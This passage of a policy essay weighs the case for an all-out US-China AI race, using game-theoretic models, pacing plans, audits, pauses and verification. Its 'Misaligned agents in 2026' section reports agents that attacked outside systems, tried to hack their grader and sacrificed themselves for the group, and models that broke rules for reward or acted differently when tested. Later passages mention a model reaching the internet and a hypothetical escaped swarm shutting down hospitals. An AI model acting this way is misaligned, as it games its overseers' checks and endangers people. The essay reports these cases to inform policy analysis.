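Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster in several cases, calculated from their formulas. μ is 1 except in the last row, where it is 2, so capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

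| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually increase the danger. When nobody knows how capable the teams are, a team with many rivals is unlikely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

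Lower enmity always reduces the danger. A government that makes the emergency argument by comparing a rival's success to massacre or enslavement has set its enmity close to 1. Officials who come to believe the comparison may cut safety further, even if neither the technology nor the rival has changed.

More surprisingly, in every case that Armstrong and colleagues consider, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. A team that knows it is weak may take more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close may cut safety to stay ahead. But when enmity is low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capabilities than knowing only their own, as the third row shows.

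These teams choose their safety levels only once, whereas real competitors can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger begins when AI gets ahead of safety. The firms race if the danger is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium if it is high, because each firm has too much to lose. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are possible.

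Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. This differs from the earlier result that ignorance is safest, but both can be true. In a single contest, knowing a rival's strength may tempt a team to gamble. In a long one, restraint is easier to sustain when each side can see that the other is still holding back.

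### When loss of control is worse than losing

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team at full enmity counts a disaster as no worse than a rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and let even bitter rivals count a disaster as far worse than the other's victory. They assume that a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins, based loosely on expert surveys, and that a state that pauses has no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. Losing control harms both states by an amount *C*.

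For two equally matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, each state races even if the other pauses.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to do whatever the other does.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

So both states race if losing control is only slightly worse than losing the race, and neither does if it is much worse. When one state is ahead, there can also be a middle range in which the leader pauses and the other races to overtake it. Supporters of racing fear this case most, and Roussel and colleagues accept that it can happen.

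The assumption that a pause is perfectly safe favours pausing, so the exact thresholds matter less than the reasoning behind them. A state that regards extinction as far worse than defeat has a selfish reason for restraint.

### Misaligned agents in 2026

Estimates of the danger can now draw on actual incidents as well as theory. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei writes that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents.

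Rendall and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes knowingly break rules to earn a reward in training. The most advanced models can also often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

The incidents show that developers cannot yet reliably keep their agents within limits. They do not show that a superintelligence would escape human control, or how much racing would add to the risk. A more capable system might be better aligned, but it might also be better at hiding what it was doing.

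Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates how much speed could affect the risk of catastrophe. In his scenario, three companies race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule stretched this period to 69 months, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent.

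Gan does not present these figures as forecasts. He takes the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, and he assumes that safety knowledge builds up and makes every later system less dangerous. If that knowledge did not help with more advanced systems, slowing down would achieve much less.

### A worked comparison

An example with invented probabilities and harm scores shows how the dangers of racing and not racing might compare. Harm is scored relative to losing control, which counts as 100.

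| Danger | Chance without racing | Chance with racing | Harm score | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival dominates | 30% | 15% | 50 | −7.5 |
| Loss of control | 5% | 12% | 100 | +7 |
| War | 2% | 4% | 50 | +1 |

Racing halves the chance that the rival will dominate, which is a gain of 7.5. But it also adds a harm of 7 from loss of control and 1 from war, for a total of 8. In this example, racing does slightly more harm than good, even though it works exactly as its supporters hope.

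The result is very sensitive to the numbers. Racing would break even if domination had a score of about 53 instead of 50. It would come out ahead if it raised the chance of losing control to 11 per cent instead of 12, and nobody can estimate that chance to within one percentage point. But the table leaves out the danger to democracy at home. If racing added a 3 per cent chance of an American dictatorship with a score of 50, its expected harm would rise to 9.5.

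Much depends on whether domination is nearly as bad as extinction. If both scored 100, racing would bring a gain of 15 and a loss of 8. Some people during the Cold War said "better dead than Red", which rates domination as at least as bad as death. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

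Compton's view is easier to defend. People under a terrible government may still have children who one day live under a better one, whereas extinction rules this out. If AI made a dictatorship permanent, as Aschenbrenner fears, the difference would be smaller. But supporters of racing would need good evidence that it would be permanent before they treated it as equally bad as extinction.

### Would a lead buy time for safety?

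Some supporters of racing accept these dangers but argue that a large lead is the best protection against them. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could use part of its lead to work on alignment. Gan's scenario gives this some support, because about three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. A developer that slowed down just before then would face most of the danger with more safety knowledge.

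A lead only helps if the leader is willing to give some of it up. Officials who had waived safety tests because every month mattered would have to decide, when they were close to winning, that they could spare a few months. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present US government would do this. They note that it has announced its aim of dominating AI globally but has shown little concern for alignment.

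Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's expectation that the United States would then use its strength to set up an international safety regime. They argue that this assumes the country could reach superintelligence without provoking a war, and then either intimidate China into accepting the regime or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

A lead might also make the other side more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a study in which people competed in a simplified race and could choose unsafe development to go faster. Those who fell behind were more inclined to choose it. Governments may not behave like players in an experiment, but if China reacted in the same way, a longer American lead would make the Chinese program more dangerous, and a disaster that began in a Chinese laboratory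 could kill Americans.

Dropping safety measures may not add much to America's lead. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes the United States has about ten times China's computing power and estimates that concrete safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If this is even roughly right, the United States could keep both its lead and its safety tests. The estimate does not cover a complete halt, which would reduce the lead much more.

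### Will someone build it anyway?

Another reply is that restraint is pointless because somebody else will build superintelligence anyway. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes how a company or country that pauses while the others continue could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that a country's own rules for slowing AI can raise the global risk. If the rules slow the leader late in development, the follower may catch up when both have highly capable systems. The world would then have two dangerous programs in close competition instead of one program with time to spare.

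Gan is a little more optimistic about companies. In his model, when one company slows down, its rivals also slow down, but not by as much. Total risk therefore falls, though by much less than under a rule that bound everyone.

These findings are good evidence that stopping unilaterally may achieve little, but they don't support racing without safeguards, because a government can keep developing AI while still testing it. If a rival is likely to build a dangerous system whatever the United States does, it is hard to see how building a second one would protect Americans from the first.

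Winning the race might not stop the rival either. A Chinese laboratory could still build an unsafe superintelligence a year after an American one had built a safe system. To prevent this, the United States would have to police AI research worldwide, and keep doing so as computers became cheaper.

The claim that someone will build it anyway can also be partly self-fulfilling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that American racing could convince China that restraint is hopeless. America would then have partly created the danger, and Walzer does not let a state claim an emergency to escape a disaster that it would cause and could avoid by changing its aims.

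This reply would be much stronger if a rival were certain to race, because most of the danger would then exist whatever the United States did, and racing might add only a little. But officials would need evidence about that rival's plans, not just a general belief that technology cannot be stopped.

### Should the careful side win?

If somebody is going to build superintelligence, it seems better for the most careful country to do it first. Anthropic makes a related argument that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules that govern it. It thinks the United States and its allies already have a large lead in computing power, and that their main task is not to waste it.

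If the Americans are in fact more careful, this is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. But it gives little support to an all-out race, because a country that drops its safeguards to win gives up the caution that made its victory desirable.

Suppose a careful America has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 5 per cent chance of losing control if it wins, while China has a 20 per cent chance of losing control if it wins. The total chance of a loss of control is 11 per cent. Suppose racing raises America's chance of winning to 80 per cent, but also raises its chance of losing control to 12 per cent. The total then rises to 13.6 per cent, even though the more careful side is more likely to win.

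With these numbers, racing would reduce the total danger only if China's chance of losing control were above 33 per cent. Supporters of racing might believe it is, but they would need evidence about Chinese safety practices, since an authoritarian government could be cruel to its citizens and still be very careful with machines that might overthrow it.

### When the argument defeats itself

The argument defeats itself if, by its supporters' own estimates, racing would add more expected harm than it removed. Supporters can check this by multiplying how much racing lowers the chance of domination by how bad domination would be. They must then do the same for each danger that racing increases, and compare the two totals. They can use their own values, but they must count the harm from an American disaster as well as from a Chinese victory.

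Racing is most likely to fail this test if a rival is racing only because the United States is, or if an intelligence explosion would leave no time to correct mistakes. It also does badly if a slower program would keep most of the lead. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, presents the extreme case. It calls AI development "a race to suicide" because Yudkowsky and Soares believe superintelligence would kill everyone, no matter who built it. If they are right, there is nothing to gain by coming first.

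According to the same page, a reckless government might take the gamble if it expected a 95 per cent chance of great power and only a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. So the argument does not defeat itself merely because racing is dangerous. It can pass the test if racing greatly reduces the chance of a terrible defeat and adds little to the other dangers. This might be true if the rival were already racing, could not be persuaded to stop, and were far more likely to lose control of its AI.

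Katzke and Futerman describe such a case. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which the United States regards as equally ruinous whatever the outcome. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead, because doing so would cut its chance of ruin from 20 per cent to 10. Katzke and Futerman still favour cooperation, which could reduce the chance that either country builds superintelligence.

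But in the same example, racing could put a country like Bolivia in more danger. If China were also 10 per cent likely to lose control of a superintelligence that it built, the chance of a global disaster would be 2 per cent if the United States held back and 10 per cent if it went ahead. By racing, the United States would halve its own risk but make everyone else's five times as great. Even when racing is in a state's own interest, its government would still have to justify imposing that extra risk on people who had no part in the race.

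## Is there a less dangerous way to meet the threat?

A race could reduce the total danger and still be unjustified, because the doctrine lets a state break a basic limit only as a last resort. If a less harmful measure has a reasonable chance of averting the danger, the state must use it, even if it is slower or costs more. For example, if officials could get a model into service by June either by skipping a test for dangerous abilities or by spending an extra $2 billion on computers to finish the test sooner, they would have to spend the money.

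Officials do not have to try every alternative before turning to an all-out race, because they could always hold another round of talks, and some dangers would arrive before the talks ended. But they need good reason to believe that the alternatives would fail. An alternative only has to prevent domination by a hostile state, so a policy that left neither country able to dominate the other would be enough, even if nobody won the race.

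Many alternatives involve holding back more powerful AI for the sake of safety. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "capability restraint" and treats it as one of three things that safe development depends on, along with safety research and risk evaluation. Other alternatives would protect the American lead, so that the country could hold back with less risk of losing it.

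### Amodei's plan for pacing

By "pacing", Amodei means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, while outsiders check that they do. The plan he published in September 2026 has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
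2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors and has since begun working with such evaluators. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down, according to Gibson (2026), *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have also signed a statement calling for the tools that pacing would need.

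*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law based on five principles. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, and pace the most advanced AI more generally. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

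Nobody has settled what a speed limit would measure. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, mention several possibilities, including a model's capabilities and the computing power a company uses to develop new systems. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors. For example, a company might have to keep the existential risk it creates below 1 per cent per month. This is less strict than it sounds, because a monthly risk of 1 per cent adds up to about 11 per cent over a year, or about 30 per cent for three such companies if their risks were independent. Assessors would also have to measure a risk that experts disagree about widely.

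In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed a simpler trigger for a pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, and when a model failed, its developer and the other participants would pause certain work until they had adequate precautions. This avoids quantifying the risk, but it depends on tests that catch the danger, and the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested.

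Critics object to letting companies set their own pace. Karpf cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Karpf also points out that Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. These are good reasons to distrust a voluntary plan. A law would answer the first objection, provided the companies did not write it to suit themselves.

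Others think the plan would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the race either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both routes. Its safeguards rely on an owner being able to withdraw a faulty model, which is impossible once anyone can download it. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months.

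Qwen's popularity gives China commercial influence, but that is far less serious than massacre or enslavement, so it cannot show that racing is a last resort. A Chinese superintelligence might be that serious. Whether pacing would make a Chinese superintelligence more likely depends on how much of the American lead pacing used up.

The plan also faces serious practical obstacles, some of them from the US government. Leicht says that Trump is not interested, that Congress seems unlikely to act in time, and that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer refused to join. Competition law might stop the companies from coordinating without official approval. But the government could remove some of these obstacles itself, so it cannot refuse to permit a slowdown and then cite the lack of one as proof that it has no alternative to racing.

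### The White House Accord

Trump has accepted some outside checks. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by company boards.

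The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. Each company now has until 31 December to form a team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January. But the Accord is voluntary, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The White House has considered giving the commitments legal force.

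In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. If an auditor discovered that a model deceives its developers, the company could still go on training it.

Even so, the Accord weakens the claim that precautions are too risky for the United States. The president says that whoever wins AI wins, yet he has agreed that his country's leading developers should submit to audits. He evidently does not expect those audits to lead to a Chinese victory.

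### Pauses that have already happened

OpenAI has gone further than the Accord by stopping some of its work. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

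OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it used the second pause to change how it works. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Gibson reports that earlier in September the company had also delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards.

US government action has also caused an interruption, leaving two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. As the title suggests, Rasser wants officials to have options between those extremes.

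OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If both had stopped all progress, which the August pause did not, the delay would have been less than a quarter of the 3.6 months METR's time horizon takes to double. It would have been a little over a quarter of a three-month lead over China, which is the low end of most estimates.

The pauses are the best evidence that a leading developer can stop when something goes wrong, fix the problem and carry on. But they were short, and OpenAI's competitors did not have to stop with it. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research, roughly 15 to 30 times as long as the two pauses combined. A company that can withstand a delay of a few weeks may not be able to withstand one that long.

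### Talks with Beijing

A slowdown of a year or more would be much safer for the United States if China slowed down too. During Xi Jinping's visit in September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American and Chinese statements are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where Beijing writes "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

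Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the U.S.-China AI talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight. He wants a channel for either side to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

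A hotline between the United States and China could prevent a war without slowing either country's AI development. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents escaped and shut down hospitals in Shanghai. Chinese leaders might take this for a deliberate attack unless American officials could quickly tell them it wasn't and help them stop the agents. Even supporters of racing should want a hotline, since it would be useful whether or not the two countries were racing.

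Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the U.S. and Chinese governments to define urgent safety concerns together and share research. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to China's fierce opposition to American efforts to contain its economy, and thinks Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

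Amodei may not be the best person to persuade Beijing. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps advanced chips from it. These aims are awkward to combine but not incompatible, since the United States negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union while restricting the technology the Soviets could buy.

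Other countries would have no part in a deal between Washington and Beijing, though an accident could kill their people. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a process in the United Nations General Assembly on how to verify limits on advanced AI. It would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards. This would give Bolivians some say in the risks they bear. The process would probably be slow, but under the test of last resort, that rules it out as an alternative to a race only if the danger is likely to arrive first.

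### Could each side check the other?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to slow down for long if it has only the other's promise to do the same, and Aschenbrenner rejected a safety treaty with China because he feared secret cheating. Supporters of a treaty therefore need to show that inspectors could detect cheating in time.

Inspectors would have to find the other side's large data centres and learn what the chips inside were doing, preferably without seeing trade secrets. They would also have to notice improvements in software, which researchers can make without any new construction. Leicht and Singer regard verification tools as essential, but Singer says the science is "nascent" and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

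Verification does not have to be perfect, however, if the agreement is to slow down instead of stopping. Suppose both countries agree to improve their AI at half the speed they could manage, and China secretly goes at full speed for six months before inspectors notice. China would make six months' worth of progress while the United States made three. An American lead of six months would shrink to three, and the United States could then speed up again, but a lead of only three months would be gone.

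This calculation assumes steady progress. If AI were rapidly improving itself, six months of cheating could be decisive. An agreement would therefore be safest if the two countries reached it before AI began improving that quickly. They would also need to be able to detect cheating sooner.

For now, the United States would be unwise to rely on a treaty for its security when nobody knows how to verify one. But verification may be possible, and a government that invested heavily in faster AI and very little in verification would be to blame if it later had no way to trust an agreement. Bellamy similarly blames Britain's lack of options in 1940 on its air force's earlier choices.

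### Protecting the lead

The United States could also try to keep its lead by slowing China down, without dropping any safety test. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits the democracies' large advantage in computing power to their innovation and to American export controls, which both parties have supported. The controls seem to have some effect, since they threaten to slow Moonshot's releases.

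Better security might do even more. If the estimate by Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra is right, stopping Chinese distillation would widen the American lead to about 18 months. The United States could then pause for six months, as Aschenbrenner once suggested, and still be about a year ahead. Companies could reduce distillation by blocking accounts that collect a model's answers in bulk, and could also make the models themselves harder to steal. Anthropic has a commercial interest in measures against distillation, so people outside the company should check Chhabra's estimate.

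Letting fewer researchers handle a model's parameters will slow their work, and every outside evaluator with an employee's access is another person spies might recruit. The risk of spying is a reason to vet evaluators carefully, but both drawbacks are minor compared with losing control of a superintelligence.

Export controls are harder to classify as a peaceful alternative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count attempts to slow competitors as part of racing, and China may respond by trying harder to make its own chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the controls and the common belief in Washington that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. Doubts about whether the controls will last also weaken them, because Chinese and American companies have less reason to adapt if they expect a president to trade the controls away. Still, restricting chip sales exposes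 far fewer people to the risk of death than releasing an untested superintelligence, or than threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres, as some strategists have proposed.

### How much delay can the leader afford?

All these measures have weaknesses, but a supporter of racing has to show that they would fail even in combination. Stronger security could lengthen the American lead, binding audits could show when to use some of that lead, and research on verification could make a later agreement possible. The United States has not seriously tried this combination, so on the evidence of late 2026 it cannot claim that an all-out race is its last resort.

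A slowdown might not need China's agreement to begin. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could slow down alone, and notes that the usual case for global coordination depends on the assumption that China would otherwise overtake the United States. If China could not do so within a year, for example, the United States could use part of that year for safety without negotiating first.

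But there are few examples of restraint so far. Several companies have called for a slower pace, and OpenAI has stopped some of its work for a few weeks. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents, but neither has agreed to slow down. This shows that a country in the lead can safely accept a short delay, but not that rivals can keep up a slowdown for a year or two, or that a country could safely pause if its rival were level with it.

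The case for racing would therefore be stronger if the American lead disappeared. Even then, officials would have to look at each safeguard separately. The government might still have time for a two-week test for the ability to make biological weapons even if it had no time for a six-month pause, and a good reason to reject the pause would not justify dropping the test.

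## What follows if both rivals claim an emergency?

A Chinese official could swap the names of the two countries in the American argument for an all-out race, and most of it would still work. The official could say that the first state to control superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that the United States is close to getting there first. The official could even say that the danger is closer for China, since American companies are several months ahead. If the argument permits Washington to drop its safety tests, it seems to permit Beijing to drop its own, and each government would then increase the danger to the other.

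An American might answer that the two cases only look alike. Walzer's doctrine requires that a state actually face something like massacre or enslavement, and claiming to face it isn't enough. Bethmann Hollweg, for example, pleaded necessity in 1914, but his claim was false. If American domination would leave the Chinese people alive and free, China has no supreme emergency.

This is right about the doctrine, but governments have to act on what they can find out. Chinese officials can't know American intentions any better than Americans can know theirs, and the US government has announced that it aims to dominate AI globally. They could also be afraid without thinking badly of Americans, because an American superintelligence that escaped control would threaten people in Shanghai as much as people in Chicago. Both governments could therefore reasonably believe that they face an emergency,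 even if only one of them is right.

A principle can permit both sides to act without contradicting itself. In an example usually credited to the Greek philosopher Carneades, two shipwrecked sailors reach for a plank that can hold only one of them, and many people think either sailor may take it. But in that case one sailor survives and no bystanders are hurt, whereas an AI race might destroy both rivals and kill bystanders too. Supporters of the doctrine can try to avoid this result by restricting who may claim an emergency, or they can let both sides claim one and accept the consequences.

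### Only just states may claim an emergency

Rawls restricts the supreme emergency exemption to well-ordered societies, so only the United States could claim it if the United States is well-ordered and China is not. Even the nonliberal societies that Rawls calls "decent" and counts as well-ordered must respect human rights, so China's mass detention of Uyghurs would probably disqualify it.

The restriction would be hard on ordinary Chinese people. If a foreign state really were about to exterminate them, their government would not be permitted to defend them by the means permitted to Churchill's government in defending the British, because of rulers they never had a chance to vote out.

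The restriction would also have little effect in Beijing. Chinese officials don't regard their country as an outlaw state, and no judge has the authority to tell them that it is one. If they raced anyway, Americans would face the same danger as before. The restriction might eventually exclude the United States too. Rawls counts states that go to war to advance their own interests as outlaws, so a government that used superintelligence to fight such a war would lose the exemption it had relied on to build it.

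Rawls's supporters are right that it matters who wins, but the test of gravity already covers this because it depends on what the winner would do to the loser. Under that test, a Chinese victory could count as a graver danger than an American one without any rule about which governments may plead an emergency.

### Only the victim of aggression may claim one

Limiting the exemption to victims of aggression fits the case of Britain in 1940, and outsiders can check whether a state has been attacked more easily than they can judge whether its society is just. Neither the United States nor China has attacked the other, so under this limit neither could at present use an emergency to justify racing.

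The drawback is that a state might have to wait until its rival was unstoppable. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer allows a state to defend itself a little earlier. It may strike first if an enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thinks Israel met this test in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had moved up to its border.

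The test is harder to apply to AI. An army on the border has few peaceful uses, but a model that can design weapons may also be able to design medicines. If officials stretch the word "aggression" to cover hostile acts short of an attack, the symmetry returns, because China can point to American chip controls and the United States can point to Chinese distillation of its models.

### Both may claim one

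Letting both sides invoke the doctrine treats Chinese and American lives equally. But it permits each government to endanger the other, so it gives them no guidance on avoiding a disaster that neither wants.

How much it matters that both rivals claim an emergency depends on what the emergency permits them to do. Both countries become less safe if each government releases an untested superintelligence, but not if each seizes chips from its own companies and uses them to protect hospitals and power stations from hackers.

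The contractarian view that Statman considers suggests a way to separate these cases. If states had to agree on a rule for emergencies without knowing who would be ahead in AI, they could allow seizing chips for defence but would have good reason not to allow releasing untested systems, because any of them might be the victim. Supporters of an all-out race would find this unsatisfying, since it keeps the doctrine but removes the permission they wanted from it.

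### The security dilemma as a game

Two states can also push each other into a race without either wanting to dominate. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures make another less secure and provoke it to respond. American restrictions on China's access to chips are an example. Caixin Global (2025) reports that China's drive for self-reliance intensified after the United States began restricting its access to key technologies in 2018. American officials can then point to this drive as evidence that China is racing. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) observe that both governments recognise the risks of advanced AI, but each worries that restraint would give the other an advantage.

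The table scores the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Each cell lists the American score first, then the Chinese score.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. The term "stag hunt" comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to chase a passing hare. Each country likewise does best if both hold back. Racing alone scores only 3 because the winner might still lose control of its AI or provoke a war.

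With these scores, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same, and race if it thinks the chance is lower.

If a country that races alone scores 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Trust no longer helps, because even a government certain of the other's restraint would do better to race.

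If the race is a stag hunt, governments mainly need to reassure each other, so regular talks and visible safety work may be enough. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, they also need inspections and penalties that make racing alone less attractive.

Emergency language can lead a country to race even if the game is still a stag hunt. Suppose American officials become convinced that defeat would mean enslavement, and lower the score for being left behind from 1 to −5. A country that races against an equal rival still has about a 50 per cent chance of losing, so the score when both race falls from 2 to −1. The United States should now hold back only if it thinks the chance of Chinese restraint is above 80 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 70 per cent would have held back before but will now race, even though neither China nor the technology has changed.

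Chinese officials also hear the speeches. If they hear that America faces an emergency, they will think America more likely to race, which gives them more reason to race themselves. American officials who see this will become even less confident that China will hold back.

Fear of defeat can also turn a stag hunt into a contest in which each side races regardless of what the other does. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each state has some chance of coming second even if both pause. Suppose two equally matched states score a safe victory as 1, a safe defeat as 0 and a loss of control as −3. Under the thresholds described earlier, each prefers to race if the other races and to pause if the other pauses. If both instead score a safe defeat as −1, each prefers to race in either case. Loss of control still scores −3, but it is now 2 points worse than a safe defeat instead of 3.

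The same process can work in reverse, because a government that becomes more afraid of losing control of its own AI will see less value in racing alone. Roussel and colleagues emphasise that states act on their perception of this danger, and find that this perception is growing.

Reassurance is difficult, however, if each side distrusts even the other's restraint. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, relays Chinese experts' view that both the Americans who want to slow AI down and those who don't are aiming to contain China. An American slowdown that came with tighter chip controls might therefore do little to persuade Beijing that it could safely hold back.

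### What Chinese officials say about AI and security

Chinese officials often describe AI as a security problem, but their fears mostly differ from Aschenbrenner's. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article calling AI a new strategic battleground among major powers. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he warned of a "direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security" from hostile groups that use AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply. He also warned of cyberattacks, foreign spying and algorithms that might influence the outcome of battles.

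Chen Yixin based his article on Xi Jinping's "holistic approach to national security", a doctrine from 2014 that extends security far beyond military defence and treats political security as its foundation. In the part of the article that Cowhig (2026) translated on his blog, Chen Yixin urges China to use its ability to mobilise resources nationwide. But he also wrote that innovation should be the driving force and security "the baseline requirement". Hegseth, by contrast, told American officials to accept the risks of imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. This comparison makes China look somewhat better than it should, because Chen Yixin's idea of security includes protecting the Communist Party from criticism.

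Outside observers describe Beijing's priorities similarly. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026), Puel considers China's AI race inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. A threat to the Party's rule would not be a supreme emergency by Walzer's standards.

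The Chinese phrase closest to emergency language is "extraordinary measures". In October 2025 the Party's leaders proposed using them to achieve breakthroughs in fields such as chips, machine tools and basic software, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*. AI was not on that list. The five-year plan that China's legislature passed in March 2026 promised extraordinary measures to help China become a global leader in AI and quantum technology, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

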